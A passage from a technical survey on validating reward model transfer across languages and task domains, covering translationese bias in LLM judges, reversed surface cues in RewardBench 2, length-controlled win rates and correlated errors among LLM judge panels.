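1. Take a human-written answer and back-translate it with NLLB 3.3B.
2. Keep the pair if the two versions differ in length by no more than 5% of their tokens.
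3. Ask the judge which version is better, then ask again with the order reversed.
4. Discard the pair if the judge's choice changes with the order.

They then calculated

bias severity = consistent choices of the machine version / all consistent choices.

Suppose a judge makes 160 consistent choices and picks the machine version in 40 of them, for a bias severity of 0.25. A judge with no preference would score about 0.5, so this judge prefers the human version by three to one. A score above zero shows that the judge sometimes picks the machine version, but only a score above 0.5 shows that it does so more often than not.

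The main test used Belebele, a set of reading exercises, with 200 items in each of 30 languages. GPT-4o's bias severity was low in languages with plenty of training text and much higher in those with little. Son and colleagues point out that the "human" text in Belebele is itself a human translation. The test therefore compares two kinds of translation and cannot show how a judge would treat text first written in the target language.

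Zhang and colleagues also tested a harder case by adding a factual or logical error to the machine version, so that choosing it is clearly a mistake. They used Belebele, instructions and answers from the Aya dataset, and news summaries from XL-Sum. The table gives average bias severity for a base model, the same model after ordinary fine-tuning, and their own DIBJudge.

| Dataset | Training text available | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | DIBJudge |
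|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | High | 0.091 | 0.103 | 0.043 |
| Aya | Medium | 0.111 | 0.138 | 0.055 |
| Aya | Low | 0.272 | 0.266 | 0.164 |
| Belebele | High | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.012 |
| Belebele | Medium | 0.091 | 0.085 | 0.013 |
| Belebele | Low | 0.126 | 0.117 | 0.097 |
| XL-Sum | High | 0.071 | 0.086 | 0.022 |
| XL-Sum | Medium | 0.095 | 0.123 | 0.012 |
| XL-Sum | Low | 0.172 | 0.168 | 0.069 |

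All the averages are well below 0.5, so the judges usually rejected the flawed translation. The base model chose it about three times as often in low-resource Aya languages as in high-resource ones. Its worst result was 0.472, in Yoruba.

These mistakes could come from a bias towards translated text or from a failure to detect the error in a language the judge handles poorly. A second test, with the same error in the human version and none in the machine translation, would help to distinguish the two causes. A judge that misses errors would do badly in both tests, while a judge that favours translations would do much better in the second.

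#### Closeness to English and predictability

To look for a cause, Zhang and colleagues measured two properties of each text. The first is how close the model's representation of the text is to English. At each layer, they calculated the cosine similarity between the text's representation and the average representation of English text, then averaged over the layers. Judges chose the machine version more often when it was closer to English than the human version was.

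The other property is how easily the model can predict the text when it is also given an English translation. The measure is the average surprise per token in the machine version divided by the average in the human version, so a ratio below 1 means the machine version is more predictable. The ratio tended to be lower in pairs where the judge chose the machine version.

These are correlations, and a back-translation may be both closer to English and simpler for other reasons. But they suggest how translated Korean could be easier for an English-trained reward model to judge than ordinary Korean. Models can detect the difference. A linear classifier could tell human from machine text with 82.4% accuracy, using only the internal representations of a judge with ordinary fine-tuning.

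The results also make scores on the safety subset of *MM-EVAL* harder to interpret. If an evaluator favours translated text, the difference in origin between answers would push it towards the unsafe one and lower its accuracy. The same difference could raise the accuracy of an evaluator that favours untranslated text.

#### Training a judge to ignore translationese

Zhang and colleagues train DIBJudge to learn two representations of each text, one to capture closeness to English and predictability, and the other to support the judgment. They limit how much information the judging representation can carry and add a penalty when the two vary together. At test time, the judge uses only the judging representation. The linear classifier then distinguished human from machine text with only 50.3% accuracy, close to chance.

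The researchers report that the training reduced bias severity by an average of 80% on Belebele, 56% on Aya and 75% on XL-Sum compared with ordinary fine-tuning. In the tests with added errors, the proportional reduction was smallest in low-resource languages, where the bias was worst. The training also lowered the correlation between an answer's length and its rating from 0.55 to 0.31, although it did not target length.

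Making DIBJudge less sensitive to translationese did not lower its accuracy. The 8B version scored 91.4% on *M-RewardBench* and 87.5% on *MM-EVAL*, compared with 88.6% and 85.3% for an *mR3* judge with the same base model and training data. This suggests that judges do not owe much of their accuracy on *M-RewardBench* to translationese, as we would expect from a benchmark that translates both answers. However, the study tested LLM judges, and researchers would need to repeat it with English-trained reward models before drawing the same conclusion about transfer.

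### Ways to control for translation

The most direct control is to test the reward model on pairs written directly in the target language by native speakers or models, with preferences supplied by native speakers. This test will differ from the English one in topic and difficulty, so a lower score does not prove that transfer failed. It is better to compare the score with that of a reward model trained on native preferences and tested on the same pairs, as Wu and colleagues did in their accuracy tests.

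If native pairs are unavailable, researchers should translate both answers with the same system and settings. This removes most of the difference in translationese that could reveal which answer was preferred, but it doesn't make the text natural. Researchers should still compare translation quality within pairs, because a translator may damage a long answer or one containing code more than a short one in plain prose.

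Back-translation can show how much translationese matters on a particular test. Researchers would take pairs of answers originally written in the test language and score four versions of each pair: both answers original, both back-translated, only the preferred answer back-translated, and only the rejected answer back-translated. If the reward model were more accurate with both answers back-translated than with both original, that would mean translated tests overstate its ability in that language.

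The two mixed versions measure any preference for or against translated text. Using the Bradley-Terry formula, let q be the usual score gap in favour of the preferred answer and t the bonus for being a translation. If these are the same for every pair, then

accuracy with only the preferred answer back-translated = σ(q + t),

accuracy with only the rejected answer back-translated = σ(q − t).

Suppose the accuracies are 80% and 65%. These correspond to total gaps of about 1.4 and 0.6, so the quality gap q is about 1.0 and the translation bonus t is about 0.4. The reward model gives translations a bonus less than half the size of the usual gap between good and bad answers. A negative t could mean that the model penalises translationese or that back-translation damaged the content. Native speakers should therefore judge the same versions, to show whether translation affects the reward model's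 scores more than it affects people's judgements.

Researchers can also include native text for comparison and vary translation quality, using systems that differ widely. Zhang and colleagues tried seven translation systems when training DIBJudge and found that the choice made little difference to bias severity, but the systems' scores on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference text, ranged only from 52.4 to 59.1. In a transfer study, if an English reward model's lead over models trained on translated data shrinks as the translations improve, that would suggest poor translation had been holding those models back.

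A final control for comparisons like the one by Hong and colleagues is to translate the English training data into Korean and back, then retrain the English reward model on the result. Both models would then have learned from translated text, although the English data would have been translated twice. If the English model still does better on natively written Korean pairs, damage from translation is unlikely to be the reason.

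## Checking transfer between task domains

A reward model can also be used on a new kind of task in the same language. Domain transfer means that a model trained on preferences between chat replies, for example, can also rank programs, mathematics solutions or responses to dangerous requests.

When a reward model is applied to a new task domain in English, it can still detect every cue it learned, including stock phrases and apologies that it might miss in another language because translation changes them. But a cue may no longer point to the better answer. For example, extra length may improve travel advice but spoil an answer that should be a short refusal or a single number. A reward model that relies on length would lose accuracy on tasks that call for short answers, so researchers can test for this reliance by measuring accuracy on those tasks.

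### Results from chat, mathematics and code

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained reward models on one domain and tested them on others. They made a standard reward model and an implicit one from each of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. An implicit reward model scores an answer by how much training changed its probability. The training data were either 2,000 chat comparisons from UltraFeedback or 1,000 pairs of mathematics solutions from RewardMATH. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

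| Training data | Test data | Standard | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | The same chat pairs with answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

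The standard models trained on chat kept some accuracy on mathematics and code, but they lost more than when only the wording or language of the answers changed. Those trained on mathematics were almost perfect on a second mathematics dataset but no better than chance on chat and code. High accuracy in the source domain is therefore weak evidence that a model will transfer to other domains.

Razin and colleagues argue that implicit reward models depend more on the particular words in an answer than standard ones do. In a small controlled test, the implicit models ranked paraphrased answers correctly only about 2% of the time, while standard models made no mistakes. Yet after training on chat, the implicit models did better than the standard ones on mathematics and code. The researchers leave the reason open, but higher accuracy in a new domain does not by itself show that a model judges answers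 less superficially.

*CodeScaler* (2026) reports transfer in the opposite direction, from code to other tasks. Its reward model, trained only on code, scored higher on *RM-Bench* than SkyworkRM-8B, a general reward model. Accuracy was 83.0% against 80.6% in chat, 79.9% against 75.0% in mathematics and 76.9% against 73.6% in code. The paper concludes that learning to judge code improves judgment in other domains.

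How much this shows about transfer depends on which model CodeScaler was trained from. If that model had already been trained on chat preferences, the chat result would show that code data improved an existing ability, not that training on code preferences alone is enough for a model to judge chat. A breakdown by style would also help, because SkyworkRM-8B scored 91.8% on the Easy comparisons and only 67.0% on the Hard ones. A gain on Hard comparisons without a loss on Easy ones would be better evidence than a higher average.

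*From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) studied process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. Models trained on mathematics improved code generation by 4% on average, about as much as models trained on code. The researchers then compared mathematics and code answers using a similarity measure based on gradients, which guide a model's updates during training. Ordinary answers had a similarity of 26.75. This rose to 29.07 when the mathematics reward model had selected the mathematics answers, and to 29.42 when the code reward model had selected the code answers. The selected answers may share sound reasoning, but they could also share a tidy step-by-step layout.

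A policy can also improve in a domain where the reward model has barely been used. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a policy trained with a reward model on chat prompts scored 79.2% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, compared with 79.8% for a policy trained on mathematics with rewards for correct final answers. Only 4.4% of the 5,000 chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics, so the reward model judged few mathematics answers during training. The chat-trained policy's score doesn't show that the reward model can tell a correct solution from a wrong one, because the policy may have carried over habits it learned in chat or may already have been good at mathematics.

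### When a cue reverses

Even within ordinary chat, the strength of a cue depends on who supplied the preferences. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly three preference datasets favour certain traits, with positive scores for traits annotators favour and negative scores for those they disfavour. Verbosity scored 0.34 in MultiPref, 0.16 in votes from a chatbot arena and 0.26 in PRISM. Bold and italic text scored 0.17, 0.08 and 0.01 in the same datasets. If a reward model learned from MultiPref to score bold text higher, that cue would barely help it predict preferences in PRISM.

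Changing the task can remove a cue. In Wu and colleagues' dialogue data, the length rule was right on 66% to 71% of pairs, depending on the language. On summaries, in five of the six languages, the rule did no better than always giving the more common rating, and in German it did less than four points better. A reward model that had learned from dialogue to favour longer or shorter responses would therefore benefit little from that preference on summaries.

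Reversal is more informative than disappearance. Consider again the invented Turkish example, in which the reward model was right on 90% of pairs when surface features favoured the preferred answer and 33% of conflict pairs. Now suppose that in a new domain surface features favour the preferred answer in only 30% of pairs, down from 65%. Accuracy falls from 70% to

0.30 × 90% + 0.70 × 33% = 50%.

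A reward model that ignored surface features would still score 70%, while always choosing the better-looking answer would score 30%. The two reward models, which scored the same in Turkish, are now 20 points apart.

The calculation also shows why a score near 50% is hard to interpret. The invented model can still judge content to some extent, but its preference for appearance cancels the benefit. The chance-level results from mathematics to chat and code could come from the same kind of cancellation, or the models could have learned nothing useful for those domains. Splitting the pairs by which answer the cue favours would distinguish these cases. In the invented domain, the model chooses the better-looking answer in 74% of pairs, although that answer is labelled as better in only 30%, so its old preference has clearly carried over.

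A reward model that fails on a reversed cue may still have learned more than a surface feature. If readers in the source domain wanted detail, the model may have learned their preference correctly and failed because readers in the target domain wanted something else. Success is easier to interpret, because the model could not have succeeded by relying on the reversed cue.

### Surface features in RewardBench 2

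To find reversals, researchers need to know which cues predict the label in each domain. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, searched for such cues in RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark with six subsets. Their method works as follows:

1. Show a language model samples of the data without the labels and ask it to propose surface patterns, each written as a short test that a computer can run.
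2. Check the tests, repair faulty ones and remove duplicates.
3. Run every test on the data and look for patterns that go with preferred or rejected answers, with a correction for the number of patterns tried.
4. Keep the patterns that also hold in a separate part of the data.

An odds ratio measures the strength of each pattern. The odds of being preferred are the share of answers preferred divided by the share rejected, and the odds ratio divides the odds for answers with the pattern by the odds for answers without it. In the Safety subset, 89% of answers with apologetic language were preferred, so their odds were 0.89 / 0.11, or about 8.1. The odds ratio is 25.5, so the odds for answers without apologetic language were about 8.1 / 25.5 = 0.32, which means about 24% of them were preferred.

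The table's last column applies the same calculation to other patterns. It is needed because the published figures imply that only about a quarter of the answers are preferred, so a pattern can have a high rejection rate without being very informative.

| Subset | Pattern in the answer | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Share with that label if the pattern is present | Share if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
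| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 | 82% | 42% |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 | 81% | 41% |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Preferred | 25.5 | 89% | 24% |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 | 86% | 21% |
| Factuality | Markdown section headings | Preferred | 2.83 | 47% | 24% |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 | 84% | 72% |
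| Precise IF | None found among 95 candidates | | | | |

Longer and more formatted answers tend to be rejected in Focus, whereas chat preferences usually favor them. A reward model that had only learned to reward length and formatting should therefore do badly on Focus. The effect of formatting also seems to change direction within the benchmark, since headings predict the preferred answer in Factuality while bullet points and bold type predict the rejected one in Focus. Headings are related to bullet points and bold type but are not the same feature, so a proper test would measure headings in both subsets.

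On safety prompts, by contrast, a preference for apologies can help a reward model choose the preferred answer. Refusal phrases in answers to prompts about personal information have the highest odds ratio in the analysis, 161. Every answer containing such a phrase was the preferred one, which would normally make the ratio infinite, so its exact size means little. The pattern may not be spurious, because refusing can be the right response to these prompts. Researchers could separate the effect of refusing from that of its wording by removing the apology from good refusals, adding one to harmful answers, and checking whether the reward model's choices change.

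Some other patterns look accidental. Mismatched parentheses predict preferred answers in Math, with an odds ratio of 3.34, and the phrase "step by step" may be a habit of one of the models that wrote the answers. In Ties, the names of the Hogwarts houses from Harry Potter predict preferred answers. Ravuru and Srivastava call this topic-specific annotation noise, but the names could also be correct answers to a question about the houses. The search finds text associated with the label but doesn't distinguish surface features from content.

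#### What the search can miss

The search can find only patterns that a short program can check, so it would miss a confident tone, a subtle writing style or a bias towards certain topics. It also tests patterns one at a time, so it could miss cues that are too weak to pass individually but predict the label together. The search found no passing pattern in Precise IF, the subset that tests whether answers follow exact instructions, but that subset may still contain surface cues.

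More importantly, Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward model on these patterns. In their work on older text classifiers, a pattern's presence in the data did not always mean that a classifier relied on it. They found ten patterns in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, then edited the patterns out of examples and measured how the classifiers' predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the patterns, RoBERTa relied on six, and neither relied on the one with the highest odds ratio, about 10. Researchers still have to find out which of the RewardBench 2 patterns a given reward model relies on.

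### When language and domain change together

Studies of transfer between languages can unintentionally change the domain as well. In the summarisation experiments by Wu and colleagues, the data for German, English and Turkish all included how-to guides from WikiLingua, but the news sources differed. German had one news collection, English had two different ones, and Turkish had one of the two used for English. Applying a German reward model to English summaries therefore changed both the language and, in part, the kind of text.

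The researchers repeated some experiments using only WikiLingua, both to fine-tune the policies and to train the reward models. The table shows win rates for best-of-n, judged by PaLM-2-L and averaged over five language pairs. The comparison policy was always fine-tuned on original target-language examples and not aligned.

| Reward model and target | Policy's fine-tuning examples | All sources | WikiLingua only |
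|---|---|---|---|
| English reward model, other languages | Original | 64.7% | 57.9% |
| English reward model, other languages | Translated from English | 38.1% | 52.2% |
| Other languages' reward models, English | Original | 49.9% | 34.3% |

Fine-tuning on translated examples lowered performance by 26.6 points with all sources but by only 5.7 points with WikiLingua alone. Genre therefore probably explains much of the loss, as the back-translation results also suggested.

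The same control makes reward model transfer look less reliable. English reward models still helped in four of the five other languages, but by less on average. Reward models from the other languages had win rates of only 29% to 39% in English, so the aligned policies did worse than the unaligned one. Restricting the sources also reduced the training data, which could explain some of the decline. But a reward model that had simply learned too little should select answers of about average quality. Win rates this low suggest that the reward models gave high scores to something that PaLM-2-L rated poorly in English how-to summaries, although differences in how the policies generated answers could also have contributed.

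Changing language and domain separately avoids confounding their effects. Razin and colleagues partly did this by testing the same chat models on translated chat answers and on English mathematics and code. *Lost in Translation* varies both language and domain for its image judges, using general questions and questions about charts. A study of reward models could use the same design and report accuracy in the original setting, in a new language, in a new domain, and with both changed. If accuracy falls only when both change, testing each change alone would miss the failure.

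### How to run a reversed-cue test

A researcher who wants to test a claim of domain transfer can proceed as follows:

1. List the cues that a reward model could detect in both domains, such as length, headings, apologies and code blocks.
2. Measure how strongly each cue predicts the preferred answer in the source and in the target.
3. Fit a rule that uses only these cues to the source preferences, then apply it unchanged to the target. Its accuracy is the transfer that the cues alone would predict.
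4. Find the cues that predict opposite labels in the two domains.
5. For each of these, compare the reward model's accuracy on target pairs where the cue favours the preferred answer with its accuracy on those where it favours the rejected one.

A hand-made list of cues will be incomplete, so automatic searches are useful in the first step. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks complex data into simpler features, to find how the answers in preference pairs differ. The autoencoder can find features such as emoji use without anyone naming them in advance, so it can supplement the executable patterns of *UNMASK*.

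An average over a whole dataset can hide that the labels favour a feature in some topics and disfavour it in others. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that groups the data by topic, measures the direction of the preference within each group, and keeps only effects that have the same direction in two separate halves of the data. A preference for apologies is more likely to be spurious if it appears in every topic than if it appears only in answers to dangerous requests, where it may be sensible.

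The source data must also exclude the target domain. If a chat dataset contains some dangerous requests, a reward model trained on it can learn to favour long answers in general but short refusals when a request looks dangerous. That model would pass a reversed-cue test in safety by switching between two surface rules. The chat prompts in *Where and What to Reward?* include about 220 on mathematics or statistics, so researchers should classify the source prompts instead of relying on the dataset's name.

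Some datasets remove cues from the target instead of reversing them. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a dataset that pairs programs containing a deliberately inserted bug with their corrected versions. The dataset's creators also removed giveaways such as comments about the error. If a reward model trained on chat could pick the working program in each pair, length and formatting would be unlikely explanations, because the two programs should look almost the same.

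*RMGAP* (2026) makes the preferred style depend on the prompt. Each of its 1,097 items, which cover chat, writing, reasoning and safety, has four answers in different styles. Each answer is paired with three paraphrased prompts that call for its style. A reward model that always scored the same style highest would choose correctly for only a quarter of the prompts. To do better, it has to use the prompt, but it could do so by matching a request for brevity with a short answer, without judging whether the answer is correct.

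## Checking whether the judge shares the bias

If the reward model and the judge both favour long answers, best-of-n will select long answers and the win rate will rise, even if those answers are no better than the ones they replaced. Collecting more comparisons does not help, because it only measures the shared preference more precisely.

### A win rate without a gain in quality

A small model shows how large the effect can be. All its numbers are invented.

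1. Every answer has a quality q and a surface score s, which stands for length, formatting and the like. Both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and they are independent.
2. The reward model sees only s. The policy writes 16 answers and the reward model keeps the one with the highest s.
3. The highest of 16 such draws averages 1.77, with a standard deviation of 0.54. The selected answer's average quality is still 0, because s carries no information about q.
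4. A judge compares the selected answer with one random answer from the same policy. It scores each answer as q + w·s, where w is the judge's weight on surface features.
5. The selected answer's lead in the judge's score then has a mean of 1.77w and a variance of about 2 + 1.3w².

Treating the lead as normally distributed gives

win rate ≈ Φ(1.77w / √(2 + 1.3w²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

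| Judge's weight on surface, w | Mean lead | Standard deviation of the lead | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 1.43 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.52 | 72% |

A judge that gives quality five times the weight of surface features reports a 60% win rate for alignment with a reward model that does not measure quality. An unbiased judge would report the same 60% if alignment had raised quality by 0.35 standard deviations, so we cannot distinguish the two cases from the win rate alone.

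The example shows only that a win rate of 60% or 70% needs to be supported by evidence about the judge. It does not show that any particular study is biased. Real reward models respond to more than surface features, and in real answers quality and appearance are often related.

### How the judges compared with people

Wu and colleagues compared their two LLM judges with human evaluators. On English summaries, PaLM-2-L agreed with people 65% of the time and GPT-4 agreed with them 69% of the time. The two judges agreed with each other 72% of the time. If the human verdicts were always correct and the judges made independent errors, the judges should have agreed in only

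0.65 × 0.69 + 0.35 × 0.31 = 56%

of cases. One explanation for the extra 16 points is that the judges share a bias. Another is that both judges recognise real differences in quality that the human verdicts sometimes miss. People rating English summaries for the underlying dataset agreed with each other only 63% of the time, so any single human verdict is a noisy label.

A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, can test the second explanation. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and people and judges make independent errors. Human agreement of 63% then means that a person is right about 75% of the time. To agree with people as often as they did, PaLM-2-L must be right 79% of the time and GPT-4 87%. Two judges with those accuracies would agree in 72% of cases, which is the observed figure.

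The table repeats the calculation for the other settings. For dialogue it uses the lower of the two human agreement rates mentioned earlier, 63%.

| Setting | Expected agreement between judges if people are always right | Expected if human verdicts are noisy | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English summaries | 56% | 72% | 72% |
| Spanish summaries | 54% | 61% | 71% |
| English dialogue | 53% | 63% | 75% |
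| Spanish dialogue | 52% | 59% | 73% |

Noisy human verdicts can fully explain how often the judges agreed with each other on English summaries, but in the other three settings they agreed 10 to 14 points more than noise predicts. Some shared error is therefore plausible. The evidence is not strong, because the human agreement rates come from different texts and there were only about 200 human comparisons per language in dialogue. If each judge's true agreement with people on English dialogue were five points higher, the expected agreement between judges would be 76% and the gap in that setting would disappear. Even a real gap would not show that the shared error concerns length or formatting.

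Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the high agreement is a sign that the judges are alike, but they also take it as confirmation that the judges are reliable. They also tested PaLM-2-L on the original human preference data, where it was right on 73% to 78% of summary pairs and 71% to 73% of dialogue pairs. On dialogue, however, a judge could do nearly as well by preferring the longer reply, since their length rule scored only 2 to 6 points lower on a larger set of pairs from the same data.

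Their human evaluation is a better answer to the objection. It used 250 comparisons per language pair for reinforcement learning and 100 for best-of-n. The table gives win rates for best-of-n summaries, averaged over the six reward models.

| Language of the summaries | PaLM-2-L | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.9% | 53.7% | 58.4% |
| Spanish | 62.2% | 59.3% | 65.2% |

People favoured the aligned policies more than either LLM judge did. Under PPO, people also gave higher average win rates than GPT-4, at 62.7% against 60.5% in English and 63.8% against 59.2% in Spanish. A bias found only in LLM judges therefore cannot explain why the win rates exceeded 50%.

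A bias that people share with the reward models could still explain the transfer results. The human evaluators received the same instructions as the LLM judges, which did not tell them to ignore length or formatting. For summaries, the instructions also asked about coverage of the important information, which a longer summary can more easily provide.

In the dialogue experiments, the policies, the reward models and one judge, PaLM-2-L, all came from Google's PaLM-2 family, so that judge may share some of the reward models' preferences. Across the six cross-lingual pairs, the average win rate was 58.2% with PaLM-2-L as judge and 54.2% with GPT-4. On summaries, where the reward models came from mT5, the averages were almost equal, at 58.8% and 58.4%. These results are consistent with shared preferences within the PaLM-2 family, but the tasks differ in other ways too. In English dialogue, people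 also agreed with PaLM-2-L more often than with GPT-4, so the higher dialogue figure may be closer to human opinion.

### How to adjust a win rate for length

Hong and colleagues rely on a single LLM judge, GPT-4o, for their evaluation. They describe an ordinary AlpacaEval win rate and don't mention length control. They acknowledge that the results depend on how well OpenAI's models handle other languages and on the known biases of LLM judges.

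Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how much length can change this kind of win rate in English. They asked models to answer with as much detail as possible or as concisely as possible. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers and also wrote the ones they were compared with. Its win rate rose from 50.0% to 64.3% when they asked it for detail and fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be concise. For five weaker models, asking for detail added 0.3 to 8.7 percentage points.

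Hong and colleagues' English reward models raised the win rate by 9.5 points on average. If those models favoured longer answers, length could account for much of the gain. Comparing average answer lengths before and after alignment would show whether this is a serious possibility.

To remove the effect of length, Dubois and colleagues estimate what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long:

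1. Collect the judge's verdicts on the evaluated model's answers and the comparison answers.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts each verdict from three terms: which model wrote the answer, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction.
3. Set the length term to zero and keep the other two.
4. Average the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

The length term is

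φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the length differences),

where φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts. The tanh function levels off for large differences, so an extra paragraph matters less when an answer is already much longer.

Ignoring instruction difficulty, suppose the model term is −0.4, φ is 0.8, and every answer is one standard deviation longer than its rival. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. The raw win rate is σ(−0.4 + 0.61) = 55%, but the length-controlled win rate is σ(−0.4) = 40%, so the model wins more than half the time only because its answers are longer.

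The adjustment made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. Before it, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 22.9% with concise answers to 64.3% with detailed ones. Afterward, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

One Mistral model on the leaderboard resembles the policies in transfer studies because it used a reward model, PairRM, both in training and to choose the best of 16 answers. Its answers averaged 2,616 characters, compared with 2,049 for GPT-4 Turbo. Length control lowered its win rate from 34.9% to 30.0%. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers averaged 1,388 characters, rose from 29.0% to 40.4% and overtook it.

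A length-controlled win rate can still change with length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a model based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct that can adjust the length of its answers on request. Changing the requested length moved the model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. Length control also doesn't correct for formatting or tone unless researchers add terms for them.

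As with pairwise accuracy, it is best to report results both with and without length control, as *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) does. In its comparison of methods for reducing reward model bias, the method with the best length-controlled win rate did not have the best raw win rate.

Dubois and colleagues tested their adjustment only in English. A transfer study would need to refit the length term for each target language, because a judge's preference for length may differ between languages. The instruction difficulty term is harder to estimate, since the original method uses results from more than 120 models. Researchers with only a few policies could leave that term out and accept a less precise estimate.

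### Why more LLM judges may add little

Researchers often add judges from other companies to guard against one judge's bias. This works only if the judges make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

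*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) shows that this similarity affects judging. Nine LLM judges decided whether other models' free-text answers were correct, and they gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble each other, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated the small Qwen2.5-7B above Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

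Two studies from 2026 estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth. With n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied this formula to judges of preference pairs from RewardBench 2. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

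Using frontier judges from different companies did not lower the average correlation, which was 0.42, compared with 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one. A panel that mixed the two types was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, although its majority vote was slightly less accurate on RewardBench 2 (91.5%) than that of the three frontier judges from different companies (93.3%).

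Correlated errors can also make a small improvement look statistically significant. If three judges each compare the same 250 pairs of answers, there are 750 votes but only 250 pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that counting every vote as independent produced a significant result in up to 28% of their comparisons where a test based on pairs did not.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) reached a similar conclusion with nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 people had labelled each item. Together, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges on this task and about 2.0 on preference pairs from RewardBench. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together. With so many labels per item, a few careless annotators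 cannot explain this result, though they might explain the one in the study by Wu and colleagues.

None of these studies shows that surface features cause the shared errors. Judges could also share gaps in knowledge or be misled by the same arguments. But the results mean that agreement among several LLM judges is weak evidence that a win rate reflects quality.

### LLM judges in other languages

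A judge used in a transfer study must also work in the target language. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five judges the same content in several languages, across five tasks and a total of 25 languages. They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when a judge gives the same verdict in every language and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. The average was about 0.3. Consistency was especially poor in languages with little training text, and neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved it. *Lost in Translation* likewise found that model size poorly predicted how robust its image judges were across languages.

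Fu and Liu showed the judges only reference answers, so the right verdict was always "correct". When nearly all verdicts are the same, chance agreement is high, so kappa can be low even if verdicts rarely differ. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers in a reading task with a kappa of 0.14, which implies that its verdicts in two languages matched about 96% of the time. On mathematics, GPT-4o accepted 85% of the answers with a kappa of 0.24, which implies that its verdicts matched only about 80% of the time.

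Fu and Liu tested judgments of single answers. Most transfer studies have the judge compare two answers in the same language, so differences in strictness between languages cancel out. Yin also found lower accuracy outside English in the experiments with pairs described earlier, but the losses were modest.

Consistency across languages doesn't show that a judge is unbiased, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer would be perfectly consistent. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) therefore reports accuracy alongside kappa. Its base judge was most consistent on a dataset where it was right only 56% of the time.

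A weak judge is a problem even if its surface bias is no stronger than usual. In the worked example, suppose the judge with w = 0.2 puts half as much weight on quality, with enough random error added to keep the spread of its scores the same. The surface-only reward model still has a win rate of 60%, but the win rate of a reward model that selects purely for quality falls from 93% to 74%. Real improvements are therefore harder to distinguish from cosmetic ones in languages where the judge is weak.

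Researchers can check a judge's reliability by comparing its verdicts with those of native speakers, but not all do. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, lists work that used an LLM judge without having people check its verdicts. In one study that did check, the average kappa between people and LLM judges was 0.49 for comparisons of two answers and 0.31 for ratings of single answers. Agreement was particularly low in Bengali and Odia.

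### Judges that prefer shorter text

Some automatic judges penalise length instead of favouring it. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found this tendency in quality estimation metrics, which score a translation without comparing it with a reference translation. The researchers took professional translations that they considered free of errors and joined consecutive passages from the same document. As the text grew from one passage to five, scores on a 100-point scale fell by between 1.5 and 8.5 points, depending on the metric and language. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as a judge, showed the same pattern.

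They also compared shorter and longer translations of the same source that two bilingual raters considered equally good. On average, two trained metrics preferred the shorter version in 50.4% to 60.4% of cases, depending on the metric and the direction of translation. The bias was stronger in some languages, reaching 75.7% for one metric on translations from Japanese into English. The researchers traced the bias to training data with few long, error-free translations.

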